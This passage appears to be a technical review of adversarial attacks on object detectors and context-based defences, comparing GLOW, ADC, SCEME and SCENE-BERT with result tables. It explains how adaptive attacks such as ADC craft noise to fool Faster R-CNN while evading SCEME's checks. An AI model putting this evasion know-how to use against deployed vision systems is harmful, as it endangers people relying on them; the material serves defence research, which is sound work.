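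The study also tested JPEG compression, a common defence that does not use context, and describes the attack as resilient to it, but the results support this only for strong noise. At a noise limit of 50, compression at quality 95 lowered the full version's fooling rate on Faster R-CNN from 92.6% to 89.2%. At a limit of 10, the rate fell from 70.6% to 55.8% on Faster R-CNN and from 27.4% to 15.2% on Libra R-CNN.

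All of these results assume that the attacker and the defender use the same labels and co-occurrence statistics. The researchers name this as a limitation and suggest testing a defender who learns context from pixels instead. The ADC attack targets autoencoder-based checks, which learn context in this way.

### Giving the scene a plausible layout

A list of labels can pass a pairwise check even if the scene is absurd. Traffic lights usually appear higher in a photograph than cars and have smaller boxes, and ten books in one picture are more plausible than ten beds. The attack in *GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also accounts for the positions, sizes and numbers of objects.

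GLOW borrows its labels from a real photograph. It searches the annotated training photographs that contain the wanted label and compares the arrangement of their boxes with the scene under attack. Each candidate photograph receives the score

s = s₁ − λs₂.

The term s₁ measures how well the target object's box overlaps a box in the candidate photograph that already has the wanted label. For s₂, the method pairs the remaining boxes in the two photographs one to one to minimize their differences in position and size, then averages the mismatch left over. The weight λ is 0.5. GLOW takes the best-scoring photograph that matches more than 95% of the objects and copies its labels onto the scene.

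This largely closes the gap in the zero-query algorithm, because the copied labels all come from one real photograph and so have appeared with one another as well as with the wanted label.

The attacker may also request a category without naming an object to relabel, in which case GLOW chooses the object. For each category, it models the usual position, height and width of a box with a mixture of five Gaussian distributions. It then selects the box in the scene that is most typical of the requested category, so a wide, short box near the bottom of the picture is unlikely to become a traffic light.

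Bao and colleagues compared GLOW with four other plans, computing the noise the same way for each. They computed noise for 3,792 COCO photographs on Faster R-CNN and, for the black-box test, sent the same images to DETR. For 500 VOC photographs, they computed the noise on Faster R-CNN and a YOLO detector together. The noise could change each pixel by at most 30.

Their first measure is the fooling rate from the zero-query study, including its pairwise check. The second also requires a plausible layout. Bao and colleagues count a layout as plausible if more than half of its objects match those in a single annotated photograph, with the same label and an overlap above 0.5. The table below gives both measures in per cent for the hardest wanted labels, those least related to the objects in the scene.

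| Attack plan | COCO, Faster R-CNN: pairs / pairs and layout | COCO, DETR: pairs / pairs and layout | VOC, both surrogates: pairs / pairs and layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object only | 64 / 11 | 8 / 1 | 67 / 16 |
| Random labels for the others | 45 / 6 | 12 / 1 | 48 / 8 |
| The wanted label for every object | 89 / 18 | 21 / 1 | 52 / 13 |
| Cai and colleagues' plan | 86 / 9 | 18 / 1 | 46 / 8 |
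| GLOW | 85 / 20 | 21 / 2 | 61 / 20 |

On COCO, giving every object the label the attacker wanted fooled the pairwise check at least as often as any of the more elaborate plans, because a list with only one distinct label contains no pairs that could conflict. Bao and colleagues take this as a reason for a stricter check. It also means that high fooling rates against the pairwise check are weak evidence of a convincing scene.

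GLOW also had the highest rate when the layout counted. Its rate was more than double that of Cai and colleagues' plan, but it led the next-best plan by just two points on COCO and four on VOC. For easier wanted labels, the lead ranged from one to six points. Against DETR on COCO, no plan exceeded 4% for any wanted label, or 2% at a limit of 10. At that same limit on Faster R-CNN, the same-label plan roughly matched GLOW for the hardest labels, at 18% against 17%.

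The measure also favours GLOW, because it rewards resemblance to a training layout and GLOW builds its plans by matching training layouts. Bao and colleagues therefore asked three people to judge which of two results looked more realistic. When the attack could choose its own target object on VOC, the raters preferred GLOW to the target-only plan in 78% of pairs and to Cai and colleagues' plan in 70% in one of the two settings, white-box and black-box. In the other, they preferred Cai and colleagues' plan to GLOW in 42% of pairs. The raters saw the closest COCO layout beside each result, which may have drawn their attention to the similarity the measure rewards.

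GLOW's advantage grew when the attacker named only a category and not which object to change. On Faster R-CNN, with the hardest labels on COCO, GLOW produced the wanted category in a plausible layout in 32% of cases, compared with 21% for the same-label plan and 17% for the target-only plan. Part of that lead arose because GLOW chose a suitable object, while the other plans picked one at random. On DETR, GLOW's rate was 3%.

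### When relabelling the neighbours does not help

On VOC, when the attack had full knowledge of both detectors, the target-only plan had the highest fooling rate of all, at 67%. The same-label plan reached only 52%, although it is far less likely to fail the pairwise check. Changing more objects must have made the target itself less likely to take the wanted label here. Cai and colleagues had warned of this drawback, since the same limited noise has to produce all the changes in a plan.

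When Bao and colleagues used Faster R-CNN alone on VOC, both that drawback and most of the benefit disappeared. For the hardest labels, the target-only plan succeeded in 93% of cases, GLOW in 92% and the same-label plan in 95%. In the zero-query study, which also used Faster R-CNN on 500 VOC photographs and had the same noise limit, the target-only plan succeeded in 66.2% of cases and the best consistent plan in 93.0%.

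The two studies' results are almost identical for the consistent plans but differ by 27 points for the target-only plans. A more lenient check in the GLOW experiments would produce this pattern. The zero-query study took its co-occurrence counts from VOC, while GLOW took its reference photographs from COCO, where more pairs of categories have probably appeared together. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also chose their target objects and wanted labels differently. If it is right, an attacker who fully knows the detector gains a lot from relabelling neighbours when the check is strict, but almost nothing when it is lenient.

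For black-box attacks, GLOW's results suggest that helpers can do more than satisfy the check. On COCO, random helper labels that passed the pairwise check raised the fooling rate on DETR from 8% to 12% for the hardest target labels, from 16% to 21% for the middle group and from 23% to 27% for the easiest. Each plan had only one attempt, so extra attempts cannot be the only reason that random helpers improved transfer in Cai and colleagues' experiment. On VOC, with RetinaNet as the victim, random labels were slightly worse than none in all three groups.

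### Work since GLOW

No attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly continued this line of work, so the evidence on consistent plans still comes from detectors published by 2021. Two studies from 2024 are relevant to parts of it.

*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) studies attacks that slow a detector by making it report many objects that are not there. The researchers tried to create false detections of cars and boats in four images: a racing car on a track, a person on a beach, an aeroplane in the sky, and a plain black image. They conclude that an attack works better when the false label is close in meaning to the background, as with birds in the sky. On the black image, cars and boats were equally easy to create.

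The result is only a demonstration on four images, but it suggests a problem with inserting helper objects. Cai and colleagues choose helpers that fit the false label, and these may not fit the real background. For example, water makes it more plausible that a crosswalk is a boat, but a street may be one of the harder places to make a detector find water.

*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) instead varies which pixels the perturbation covers. Its attacks perturb one object to disrupt the detection of another, which hides the attacker's goal, and they worked against five detectors, including YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The paper claims that perturbing the target object together with its surroundings is the most important factor in the success of contextual attacks, but it bases this on a 2020 paper by Zhang, Zhou and Li rather than its own comparison.

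## How does a defence that reconstructs context detect an attack?

A pairwise check uses only the labels that a detector reports. SCEME, the defence that Li and colleagues propose in *Connecting the Dots*, uses the features from which the detector computes those labels. For each region of the image, SCEME combines the region's features with a record of how the other regions influenced them. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, tries to copy the result. If the copy is poor, SCEME flags the region. SCEME rebuilds only these numbers from inside the networks, so it doesn't produce a repaired image.

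### From proposed regions to a context profile

SCEME adds a fully connected graph to a trained Faster R-CNN, whose weights stay fixed. The graph has one node for each box from the region proposal network and one for the whole scene. Each region's node starts with a vector r, the features that Faster R-CNN uses to classify that region.

Each region then receives two messages. One comes from the scene node. The other is a weighted sum of the features of all the other regions, with larger weights for regions that are more relevant in location, size and appearance. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that merges new information into a stored vector, combines each message v with r. In its usual form, a GRU computes

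γᵣ = σ(Wᵣv + Uᵣr),

γᵤ = σ(Wᵤv + Uᵤr),

h = tanh(Wv + U(γᵣ⊙r)),

r_new = γᵤ⊙r + (1 − γᵤ)⊙h.

The matrices W and U hold learned weights, and σ maps each value to a number between 0 and 1. The reset gate γᵣ controls how much of r enters the candidate vector h, and the update gate γᵤ controls how much of the original r remains. If a feature has the value 2 and its candidate value is −1, an update gate of 0.9 gives a new value of 1.7, while a gate of 0.2 gives −0.4. The gate values therefore reflect how much the rest of the scene changed a region's features.

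SCEME uses one GRU for the scene message and another for the message from the other regions, which gives two update gates and two reset gates. The context profile of a region is

x = [r, γᵤ₁, γᵤ₂, γᵣ₁, γᵣ₂],

five vectors of equal length.

To train the graph, Li and colleagues average the outputs of the two GRUs and predict each region's category and box from the average. They randomly delete parts of r during training so that the predictions depend more on the messages. The trained graph detected objects better than the original Faster R-CNN, which suggests that the messages contain useful information. The context profile contains the original r and the gate values, but not the averaged outputs.

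### One autoencoder for each category

Li and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each category and another for background regions, using context profiles from clean photographs only. Each autoencoder compresses r and the gate values first separately and then together, so it can learn which gate values usually accompany which features. Because training needs no adversarial examples, the defence does not depend on a list of known attacks.

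For each region of a new image, SCEME uses the autoencoder for the label c that Faster R-CNN assigned to that region. The autoencoder makes a copy of x, and SCEME flags the region if the reconstruction error, which is the difference between x and the copy, exceeds a threshold.

Suppose stickers on a stop sign make Faster R-CNN classify it as a speed limit sign. The region proposals include several boxes on the sign and others on the zebra crossing, the street nameplate and the road. SCEME passes messages from these regions and from the scene node to the sign's node and records the gate values. It then gives the sign's profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs, which has learned to reconstruct their profiles in their usual surroundings. The profile of a stop sign at a crossing differs from those, so the reconstruction error is high.

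The error can be high because the sign's own features are unusual for a speed limit sign, because the gate values are unusual, or because the two rarely occur together. SCEME gives only one number for the error, so an alarm does not show that the context caused it.

The same procedure covers the other two kinds of attack. If an attacker hides the stop sign, its region goes to the background autoencoder, which has not learned to copy the profile of a sign. If an attacker makes a false object appear on the road, the road's profile goes to the autoencoder for the false category. But SCEME needs a proposed region to examine. Li and colleagues knew of no attack on the proposal network at the time and left such attacks out. Less than 1% of their own hiding attacks left the object without a proposed region.

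### Tests with changes to one object

The attacker in these tests knew Faster R-CNN's parameters and training data, and altered one object or one background region. For digital attacks, Li and colleagues used I-FGSM and kept the noise inside the object's annotated box. For physical attacks, they digitally pasted stickers with printable colours and smooth patterns only onto the object's surface.

They measured detection by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed region has a higher reconstruction error than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect detection. They compared SCEME with a version whose autoencoders received only the region features r, and with Feature Squeezing, a defence that does not use context. Feature Squeezing reduces an image's colour depth and smooths it, then raises an alarm if the model's prediction changes.

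| Attack | VOC: Feature Squeezing | VOC: region features only | VOC: SCEME | COCO: Feature Squeezing | COCO: region features only | COCO: SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscategorization, noise | 0.724 | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.681 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Hiding, noise | 0.620 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.682 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Appearing, noise | 0.597 | 0.828 | 0.869 | 0.578 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Miscategorization, stickers | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 0.699 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
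| Hiding, stickers | 0.661 | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.687 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Appearing, stickers | 0.653 | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.540 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

Digital appearing attacks were the hardest to detect, especially when the false object's box overlapped no real object. In that case SCEME scored 0.748 on VOC and 0.769 on COCO, compared with 0.924 and 0.910 when the overlap was between 0.4 and 0.5. This fits a defence that checks whether nearby regions agree, because a false object on top of a real one contradicts the regions around it.

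A high ROC-AUC can still leave many attacks undetected when false alarms have to be rare. Li and colleagues therefore tested 1,000 perturbed stop signs from COCO, all of which had fooled Faster R-CNN, and reported the share detected at several false positive rates:

| Share of clean regions flagged | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |
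| Region features only | 33% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
| SCEME | 54% | 67% | 74% | 89% | 93% |

At the strictest setting, SCEME missed 46% of the signs. It could still raise a fair number of false alarms, because the false-alarm rate is per region and a photograph contains many regions. If each image had 20 clean regions with independent errors, a rate of 0.1% would cause a false alarm in 2% of images, and a rate of 1% would cause one in 18%. Errors in overlapping regions are probably correlated, which would lower these figures.

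The test also did not include stop signs misread as speed limit signs, because COCO has no speed limit sign category. Li and colleagues trained autoencoders for background and eleven COCO categories, including stop sign, giraffe, bowl and dining table, and considered only false labels from that group. A giraffe is much more out of place at a road junction than a speed limit sign, so recall could well be lower for a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign, the example that motivated the defence.

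SCEME's margin over Feature Squeezing is poor evidence for the value of context, because the adapted version of Feature Squeezing was weak. Li and colleagues had to train a new region classifier for it, which was only 87.1% accurate on COCO's 80 categories. The version of SCEME that uses only region features is a much better comparison.

### How much of the signal comes from context?

Region features alone accounted for most of SCEME's performance. Against digital miscategorization attacks, they provided 84% of its advantage over chance on VOC and 87% on COCO. Against hiding attacks that used noise, adding the gate values barely improved performance.

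One likely reason is that noise can change a label without making the object's features typical of the new category. The attacker only needs to push the features across the boundary between two categories, which may leave them where clean examples are rare. An autoencoder could detect this without information about the rest of the scene.

However, the region features already include some context. Their receptive fields eventually cover the whole image, as Li and colleagues point out, so r can contain traces of the crossing and the road. The comparison therefore measures what the gate values add to this context, not how well SCEME would work with no context at all.

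Adding the gate values helps more when few false alarms are acceptable. On stop signs, it raised recall from 33% to 54% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but by only two percentage points at a rate of 10%. On VOC, it reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs in digital miscategorization from 13.4% to 6.2%.

SCEME could detect attacks without relations between different objects. In VOC photographs with a single object, it scored 0.927 on digital miscategorization, compared with 0.888 in photographs with three objects and 0.912 in those with six. Its score rose with the number of boxes the proposal network placed on the perturbed object, from 0.830 with one to three boxes to 0.950 with nine to twelve. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that SCEME uses agreement between regions of the same object. But they also count an attack as detected if any of the object's regions is flagged, so more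 boxes mean more chances of detection. Objects with many boxes may also be larger and easier to classify.

Regions exchange messages, so SCEME can flag a region whose pixels the attacker did not change. When noise made the detector misread a horse, SCEME also flagged the untouched person beside it, because the horse's altered features had changed the person's profile. Li and colleagues say this rarely happened.

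### Noise over the whole image

These tests limited the attacker to the target object or region, and the attacks took no account of SCEME. A follow-up by the same research group, *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), removed only the first restriction. The group spread I-FGSM noise over entire images, changing each pixel value by at most 10. This fooled Faster R-CNN in 78–96% of attempts, depending on the goal and dataset. They scored each image by the highest reconstruction error of any region in it.

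On VOC, SCEME scored 0.93 for miscategorization, 0.95 for hiding and 0.87 for appearing attacks. These scores are for whole images, but they are close to the earlier region-level scores for noise inside the box. Letting the noise extend beyond the box was therefore not enough to defeat SCEME. The attack still used the noise only to fool the detector and did not aim to push the context profiles towards normal values. Yin and colleagues later added that aim in their ADC attack, which evaded context checks in most cases.

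### Checking a scene description with a language model

SCEME needs access to the internal features of Faster R-CNN and must be retrained for a different detector. Yin and colleagues designed a check that needs only the detector's output. They divide the image into a 3 × 3 grid and turn each detected object into a word made of its category and grid cell, such as "bus, cell 5". This gives 180 possible words for VOC and 720 for COCO. The words for all the objects, sorted by position, form a sentence.

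A language model called SCENE-BERT learns from such sentences by predicting words that the training procedure has masked. During a check, it masks each word in turn and computes its confidence in that word from the others. The lowest confidence becomes the score for the whole image:

score = minᵢ P(wordᵢ | all other words).

If "boat" appears in a sentence otherwise made of cars and traffic lights, the confidence for that word should be low, and the check raises an alarm. Unlike the pairwise check described earlier, SCENE-BERT considers all the detected objects together and uses their rough positions. When Yin and colleagues ignored position, detection got worse for all three kinds of attack.

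They tested SCENE-BERT against whole-image noise and left out photographs with a single object, which have no other words to predict from. The ROC-AUC scores were:

| Dataset and detector | Miscategorization | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC, YOLO | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO, YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

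The defence could barely distinguish hiding attacks on COCO from clean images. COCO photographs contain many objects, and removing one usually leaves a sentence that still makes sense. Feature Squeezing did better on these attacks, scoring 0.74 on Faster R-CNN and 0.60 on YOLO.

On VOC with Faster R-CNN, SCEME was better than SCENE-BERT at detecting miscategorization attacks and much better at detecting hiding attacks, and the two were almost equal on appearing attacks. SCENE-BERT still caught some attacks that SCEME missed, including a bird relabelled as a boat and a horse relabelled as a dining table. Yin and colleagues suspect that SCEME's autoencoders rely too heavily on the object's appearance in such cases, which fits the strong results for region features alone.

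SCENE-BERT cannot detect a false label that suits the scene, such as "car" for a bus. Yin and colleagues argue that these attacks tend to do less harm, since a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for another car will still avoid hitting it. That is reasonable for the bus, but a traffic light relabelled as a street lamp would also fit a junction, and that mistake could be dangerous.

### Context as a set of search results

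*Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses "context" in a different sense. A re-identification system takes a picture of a person and searches a gallery for pictures of the same person from other cameras. The context is the search results, not the surroundings in the photograph.

Wang and colleagues noticed that an adversarial query tends to return a mix of different people, so they take the top 15 results from each of several search models and measure how similar the results are to the query, how similar they are to one another, and how much the models agree. A small classifier, trained on clean and adversarial queries, uses these measurements to detect attacks. Against Deep Mis-Ranking, an attack designed for such search models, it was 98.5% accurate on one dataset and 95.3% on another. With a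 single search model, and so no measure of agreement, it still reached 95.2% on the first dataset.

Their study also includes two adaptive attacks, which the tests of SCEME and SCENE-BERT lacked. The first added a term to the attack's loss that made the results look more consistent. It lowered detection accuracy by 1.3% when the attacker knew only the target model and by 3.5% when the attacker knew all the models. The second was designed to make every model return the same wrong person. It succeeded for only 211 of 3,368 queries, and the defence detected 88.6% of those, leaving about 24 undetected.

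This is encouraging for context checks, but it does not transfer directly to SCEME. An attacker who wants several differently built search models to agree on one wrong person has to fool all of them with one image. SCEME takes both the region features and the context from a single detector, so its attacker does not have to fool several models at once.

### Checks with newer models

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated SCEME's reconstruction of context profiles on a current detector. Recent defences instead compare the outputs of different models or use vision-language models, which process images and text together.

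*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a defence for automated driving that compares the output of an object detector with that of an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. If the two disagree about what is in the image, the defence treats the input as suspicious. It can respond to both local and whole-image perturbations, as long as they affect the two models differently. The method is closer to Wang and colleagues' check for agreement between models than to a test of whether an object suits its scene.

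Other defences measure how a vision-language model responds to an image. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, score how strongly an image matches each of many general text prompts. They summarize the strength of the scores, how they relate to one another, how far they deviate from those of clean images, and how stable they are under weak changes to the image. A small classifier then uses this profile to decide whether the image is adversarial. The classifier retained substantial performance on attacks absent from its training, and the evaluation included adaptive attacks. The response profile is similar in form to a context profile, but it describes the whole image and cannot be used to identify a particular region.

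Detection can depend heavily on how the text prompt is worded. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to give images and matching captions similar representations. Two prompts clearly separated clean images from most kinds of adversarial image, but a third with a similar meaning separated them poorly. Kadvil and Tal's defence, *VALD* (2026), requires no training. It first tests whether an image stays consistent under transformations that preserve its content, which quickly clears most clean inputs. Like Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, it protects vision-language models themselves.

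A vision-language model could in principle make SCEME's judgement more directly, by stating whether a speed limit sign belongs at a crossing, but its own dependence on context would be a problem. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 large vision-language models and two detectors that accept free-text categories on objects that did not fit their scenes, or on scenes that lacked an expected object. Performance fell significantly, and such models often missed obvious objects or reported absent ones. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) likewise found that the scene helped models identify objects that suited it and distracted them from objects that did not.

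This bias could help or hurt a defence. A model that reports a stop sign because the picture shows a crossing might contradict the attacker's false label and so expose the attack. It might also raise a false alarm by contradicting the correct label of a real object that is out of place, such as a boat on a trailer in a city street. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) addresses the second case more directly by looking for subjects that are normal in themselves but incompatible with their surroundings. It treats such combinations as anomalies, whereas an attack detector has to distinguish a real boat on a street from a crosswalk that noise has caused a model to label as a boat.

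## Must an attack on a context-reconstruction defence alter the surroundings?

SCEME checks whether an object's features fit the rest of the scene. An attack can succeed against it without changing the surroundings, but for some goals it succeeds much less often than an attack that alters the whole image. The only published test of this appears to be from 2021. It used the ADC attack on Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015. With noise only inside the target object's box, 59% of attempts to impose a false label both fooled the detector and passed SCEME. With noise over the whole image, the share was 80% on PASCAL VOC and 73% on MS COCO.

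### One perturbation with two aims

Yin and colleagues designed ADC as an adaptive attack. It looks for a perturbation δ that fools the detector and also keeps SCEME's reconstruction errors low. In slightly simplified notation, it minimizes

L_cls(P, C*) + α Σᵢ L_rec(fᵢ, Aᵢ(fᵢ)), with no pixel value changing by more than τ.

P holds the category probabilities that Faster R-CNN gives each proposed region, and C* is the attack plan. The classification loss L_cls is low when the detector's output matches the plan. In the second term, fᵢ is the context profile of region i, and Aᵢ is the autoencoder for the category the detector currently assigns to that region. L_rec is the reconstruction error, and α is its weight.

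The plan contains the label the attacker wants for the target object and the true label for everything else. ADC therefore aims to change only the target's label, even when its noise covers the whole image. In the paper's opening example, an intersection turns into cars that suit a false speed limit sign, but Yin and colleagues say they do not explicitly perturb the other objects, so any change to those objects' labels is a by-product.

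Yin and colleagues give two reasons why an attacker cannot solve this problem directly. First, the choice of autoencoder depends on the region's current label, so it can change during the search. Second, the autoencoders are separate from the detector, and the researchers consider it infeasible to compute a gradient through both.

The second obstacle looks practical rather than fundamental. ADC computes gradients through the autoencoders and the detector in separate steps, but an attacker who ran these networks as one program could combine the gradients with the chain rule. A stronger attack may therefore exist, so ADC's success rates are best read as a lower limit on what an attacker with full knowledge could achieve.

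### Three smaller problems

ADC replaces the joint problem with three steps.

1. **Fool the detector.** The attack ignores SCEME and takes ten I-FGSM steps that lower L_cls. Each step has size 1 on the scale from 0 to 255.
2. **Find profiles that reconstruct well.** The attack extracts the context profiles f from the altered image. Without changing the image further, it looks for small changes Δf that lower Σᵢ L_rec(fᵢ + Δfᵢ, Aᵢ(fᵢ + Δfᵢ)). No entry may change by more than 0.1. The results, f* = f + Δf, become the target profiles.
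3. **Steer the image towards them.** The attack looks for additional noise that minimizes Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ, fᵢ*) + βL_cls(P, C*). The first term measures the distance from the target profiles, and the second preserves the planned labels. The weight β is 1.

Suppose one entry of a profile is 0.8 and the autoencoder copies it as 0.6. Moving the entry to 0.7 halves the error if the copy stays at 0.6. Step two finds such changes, and step three searches for pixels that produce them.

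The noise from the first and third steps together may change each pixel value by at most 10. The second and third steps each run once, and the third has a step size of 1, so it can change a pixel value by about one unit, a tenth of the total limit. This small correction distinguishes ADC from the plain baseline attack, which aims only to fool the detector. The published pseudocode returns the image from before the correction, but this must be a mistake, because the two attacks gave very different results.

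### Results with noise over the whole image

For this test, Yin and colleagues set SCEME's threshold so that it flagged 10% of clean images, with one region above the threshold enough for an alarm. The fooling rate is the share of all attempts that fooled the detector, whether or not SCEME raised an alarm. The bypass rate is the share of those successes that SCEME did not flag. Multiplying the two gives the joint success rate, the share of all attempts that achieved both aims. (The zero-query attack's fooling rate already combined fooling the detector with passing a check.)

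The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and of SCEME, and the false labels were random. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset and goal | Plain: fooling | Plain: bypass | Plain: joint | ADC: fooling | ADC: bypass | ADC: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, miscategorization | 97.02 | 19.92 | 19.3 | 88.63 | 90.51 | 80.2 |
| VOC, hiding | 98.57 | 30.14 | 29.7 | 98.57 | 87.20 | 86.0 |
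| VOC, appearing | 90.51 | 43.62 | 39.5 | 68.20 | 96.39 | 65.7 |
| COCO, miscategorization | 93.07 | 11.89 | 11.1 | 86.90 | 83.67 | 72.7 |
| COCO, hiding | 97.27 | 11.19 | 10.9 | 90.82 | 75.52 | 68.6 |
| COCO, appearing | 78.13 | 19.35 | 15.1 | 66.36 | 86.08 | 57.1 |

At this threshold, 90% of clean images pass. Successful miscategorization attacks on VOC passed about as often, at 90.51%, so SCEME no longer separated them from clean images. Images with a false object passed more often than clean ones. On COCO, SCEME could still detect some attacks, flagging about 24% of the successful hiding attacks compared with 10% of clean images.

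A threshold that flags one clean image in ten favours the defender. That is too many false alarms for most practical systems, and raising the threshold would let more attacks through.

Having to pass the check usually made ADC fool the detector less often than the plain attack did. The drop was largest for appearing attacks on VOC, at 22 points, while hiding attacks on VOC showed no drop.

Yin and colleagues also tested a grey-box attacker, who knows how SCEME works but not its parameters or training data. This attacker trains a substitute detector and substitute autoencoders on other photographs, computes the noise on those, and then sends the image to the real system. The results, again in per cent, were:

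| Goal | VOC: fooling | VOC: bypass | VOC: joint | COCO: fooling | COCO: bypass | COCO: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscategorization | 88.05 | 92.34 | 81.3 | 76.25 | 83.86 | 63.9 |
| Hiding | 85.33 | 86.57 | 73.9 | 90.82 | 75.89 | 68.9 |
| Appearing | 68.09 | 96.38 | 65.6 | 60.51 | 85.98 | 52.0 |

Keeping the parameters secret made the detector somewhat harder to fool in several cases but gave SCEME almost no extra protection. Context profiles learned from one set of photographs evidently resemble those learned from another. This was a fairly mild test, however, because the attacker used the same network design, categories and kind of photographs as the defence, so it does not show that ADC would work against a defence of unknown design.

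### Noise only inside the target's box

The locality test keeps the adaptive attack but lets it change only the pixels inside the target's annotated box. An appearing attack has no annotated object, so in that case the region is presumably the patch of background where the false object should appear. The paper doesn't explain how it chose that region. The main paper gives the results for VOC, and its supplement adds COCO. In per cent, they were:

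| Dataset and goal | Fooling: whole image | Fooling: box only | Bypass: whole image | Bypass: box only | Joint: whole image | Joint: box only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, miscategorization | 88.63 | 66.74 | 90.51 | 88.70 | 80.2 | 59.2 |
| VOC, hiding | 98.57 | 88.63 | 87.20 | 89.33 | 86.0 | 79.2 |
| VOC, appearing | 68.20 | 34.54 | 96.39 | 95.15 | 65.7 | 32.9 |
| COCO, miscategorization | 86.90 | 67.22 | 83.67 | 88.04 | 72.7 | 59.2 |
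| COCO, hiding | 90.82 | 90.82 | 75.52 | 80.93 | 68.6 | 73.5 |
| COCO, appearing | 66.36 | 43.14 | 86.08 | 89.48 | 57.1 | 38.6 |

How much the surroundings matter depends on the attack's goal. When the noise was confined to the box, joint success for hiding attacks fell by seven points on VOC but rose by five on COCO. For miscategorization attacks, it fell by 21 points on VOC and about 14 on COCO. Appearing attacks were affected most, with joint success falling by half on VOC and by a third on COCO.

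Knowing the defence usually helped an attack more than being able to alter the surroundings. On VOC, the confined adaptive attack succeeded in 59.2% of miscategorization attempts, while the plain attack, which could alter the whole image, succeeded in 19.3%. The confined attack also did better for hiding on VOC and for all three goals on COCO. The plain attack did better only for appearing attacks on VOC, with a joint success rate of 39.5% compared with 32.9% for the confined attack.

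The rise for hiding on COCO must come from an imperfect search, since a larger mask cannot weaken the best possible attack. With a single correction step, the search can easily miss better noise.

The COCO hiding result may contain a copying error. Its fooling rate is 90.82% in all three tests (white-box, grey-box and confined to the box), but the grey-box attacker computed the noise on a different model, so an exact match to two decimal places would be a surprising coincidence. Yin and colleagues also give no margins of error, so differences of a few points are hard to interpret.

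### Does confined noise cause more context violations?

According to Yin and colleagues, miscategorization and appearing attacks succeed less often because perturbing a single object is more likely to violate the context in these attacks. Hiding attacks generally don't violate it, so their success drops little.

That can't be the whole explanation, because SCEME should then have flagged more of the confined attacks, and it hardly did. On VOC, the bypass rate fell by less than two points for miscategorization and appearing attacks, and on COCO it rose for all three attack goals. The losses came from the fooling rate, which does not depend on whether SCEME flags the attack.

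The bypass rate could, however, understate how much confinement weakens the attack, because it counts only attacks that fooled the detector. Those that still do so when confined to the box may be the easy cases. For example, suppose whole-image noise fools the detector on 89 of 100 photographs. SCEME misses 95% of the attacks in 67 easy cases and 77% in the other 22, so the overall bypass rate is about 91%. If confinement makes the attack fail to fool the detector in all 22 hard cases and lowers the bypass rate in the easy ones to 89%, the reported rate falls by only two points, although it has fallen by six points on the photographs where the attack still works.

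The published rates limit how large this hidden effect can be, assuming that the whole-image attack fooled the detector on every photograph where the confined attack did. For miscategorization on VOC, the whole-image bypass rate on the photographs where both attacks fooled the detector must then have been between 87.4% and 100%. The lower figure applies if all the attacks that stopped fooling the detector once confined had bypassed SCEME as whole-image attacks. The confined bypass rate was 88.70%, so confinement lowered the rate on these photographs by at most about 11 points and may not have lowered it at all. For appearing attacks on VOC, the same calculation gives a maximum of about five points.

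Context could still have reduced the fooling rate indirectly. The third step of ADC has to produce suitable profiles while keeping the false label. If it can change only the box, the correction might undo the false label more often. To test this, one would need to know how well the plain attack does inside the box, and Yin and colleagues do not report that. For miscategorization on VOC, the known fooling rates are:

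| Attack | Whole image | Target's box only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.02% | Not reported |
| ADC | 88.63% | 66.74% |

If the missing rate were about 75%, confinement would lower both attacks' success rates by 22 points, and SCEME would account for none of the loss. If it were 97%, confinement would not weaken the plain attack, and ADC's whole loss would come from having to evade SCEME with noise inside the box. The published results are compatible with either rate. Li and colleagues confined plain digital noise to the box in their original tests of SCEME, but they reported how well SCEME detected the attacks, not how often the noise fooled Faster R-CNN.

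The hiding results on VOC suggest that confining the noise in itself lowers the fooling rate. With whole-image noise, the rate stayed at 98.57% when the context aim was added. Confining the noise then lowered it by ten points. The smaller area is the simpler explanation, since the context aim had not lowered the rate before, though that aim may have become harder to meet inside the box.

The test did not include a condition with noise only outside the box, or one that gave the attacker an equally large region elsewhere. It therefore measures how much an attack gains from altering the surroundings as well as the box, but cannot show whether any gain comes from the location of the added region or its size.

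### How noise inside the box reaches other regions

Noise confined to the box can still change the context profiles of other regions in several ways. For example, Faster R-CNN has large receptive fields, so the features of a person beside a car can depend on the car's pixels.

SCEME adds a second route when regions exchange messages. In simplified form, the message to region j from the other regions is

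vⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ rᵢ, over all regions i other than j,

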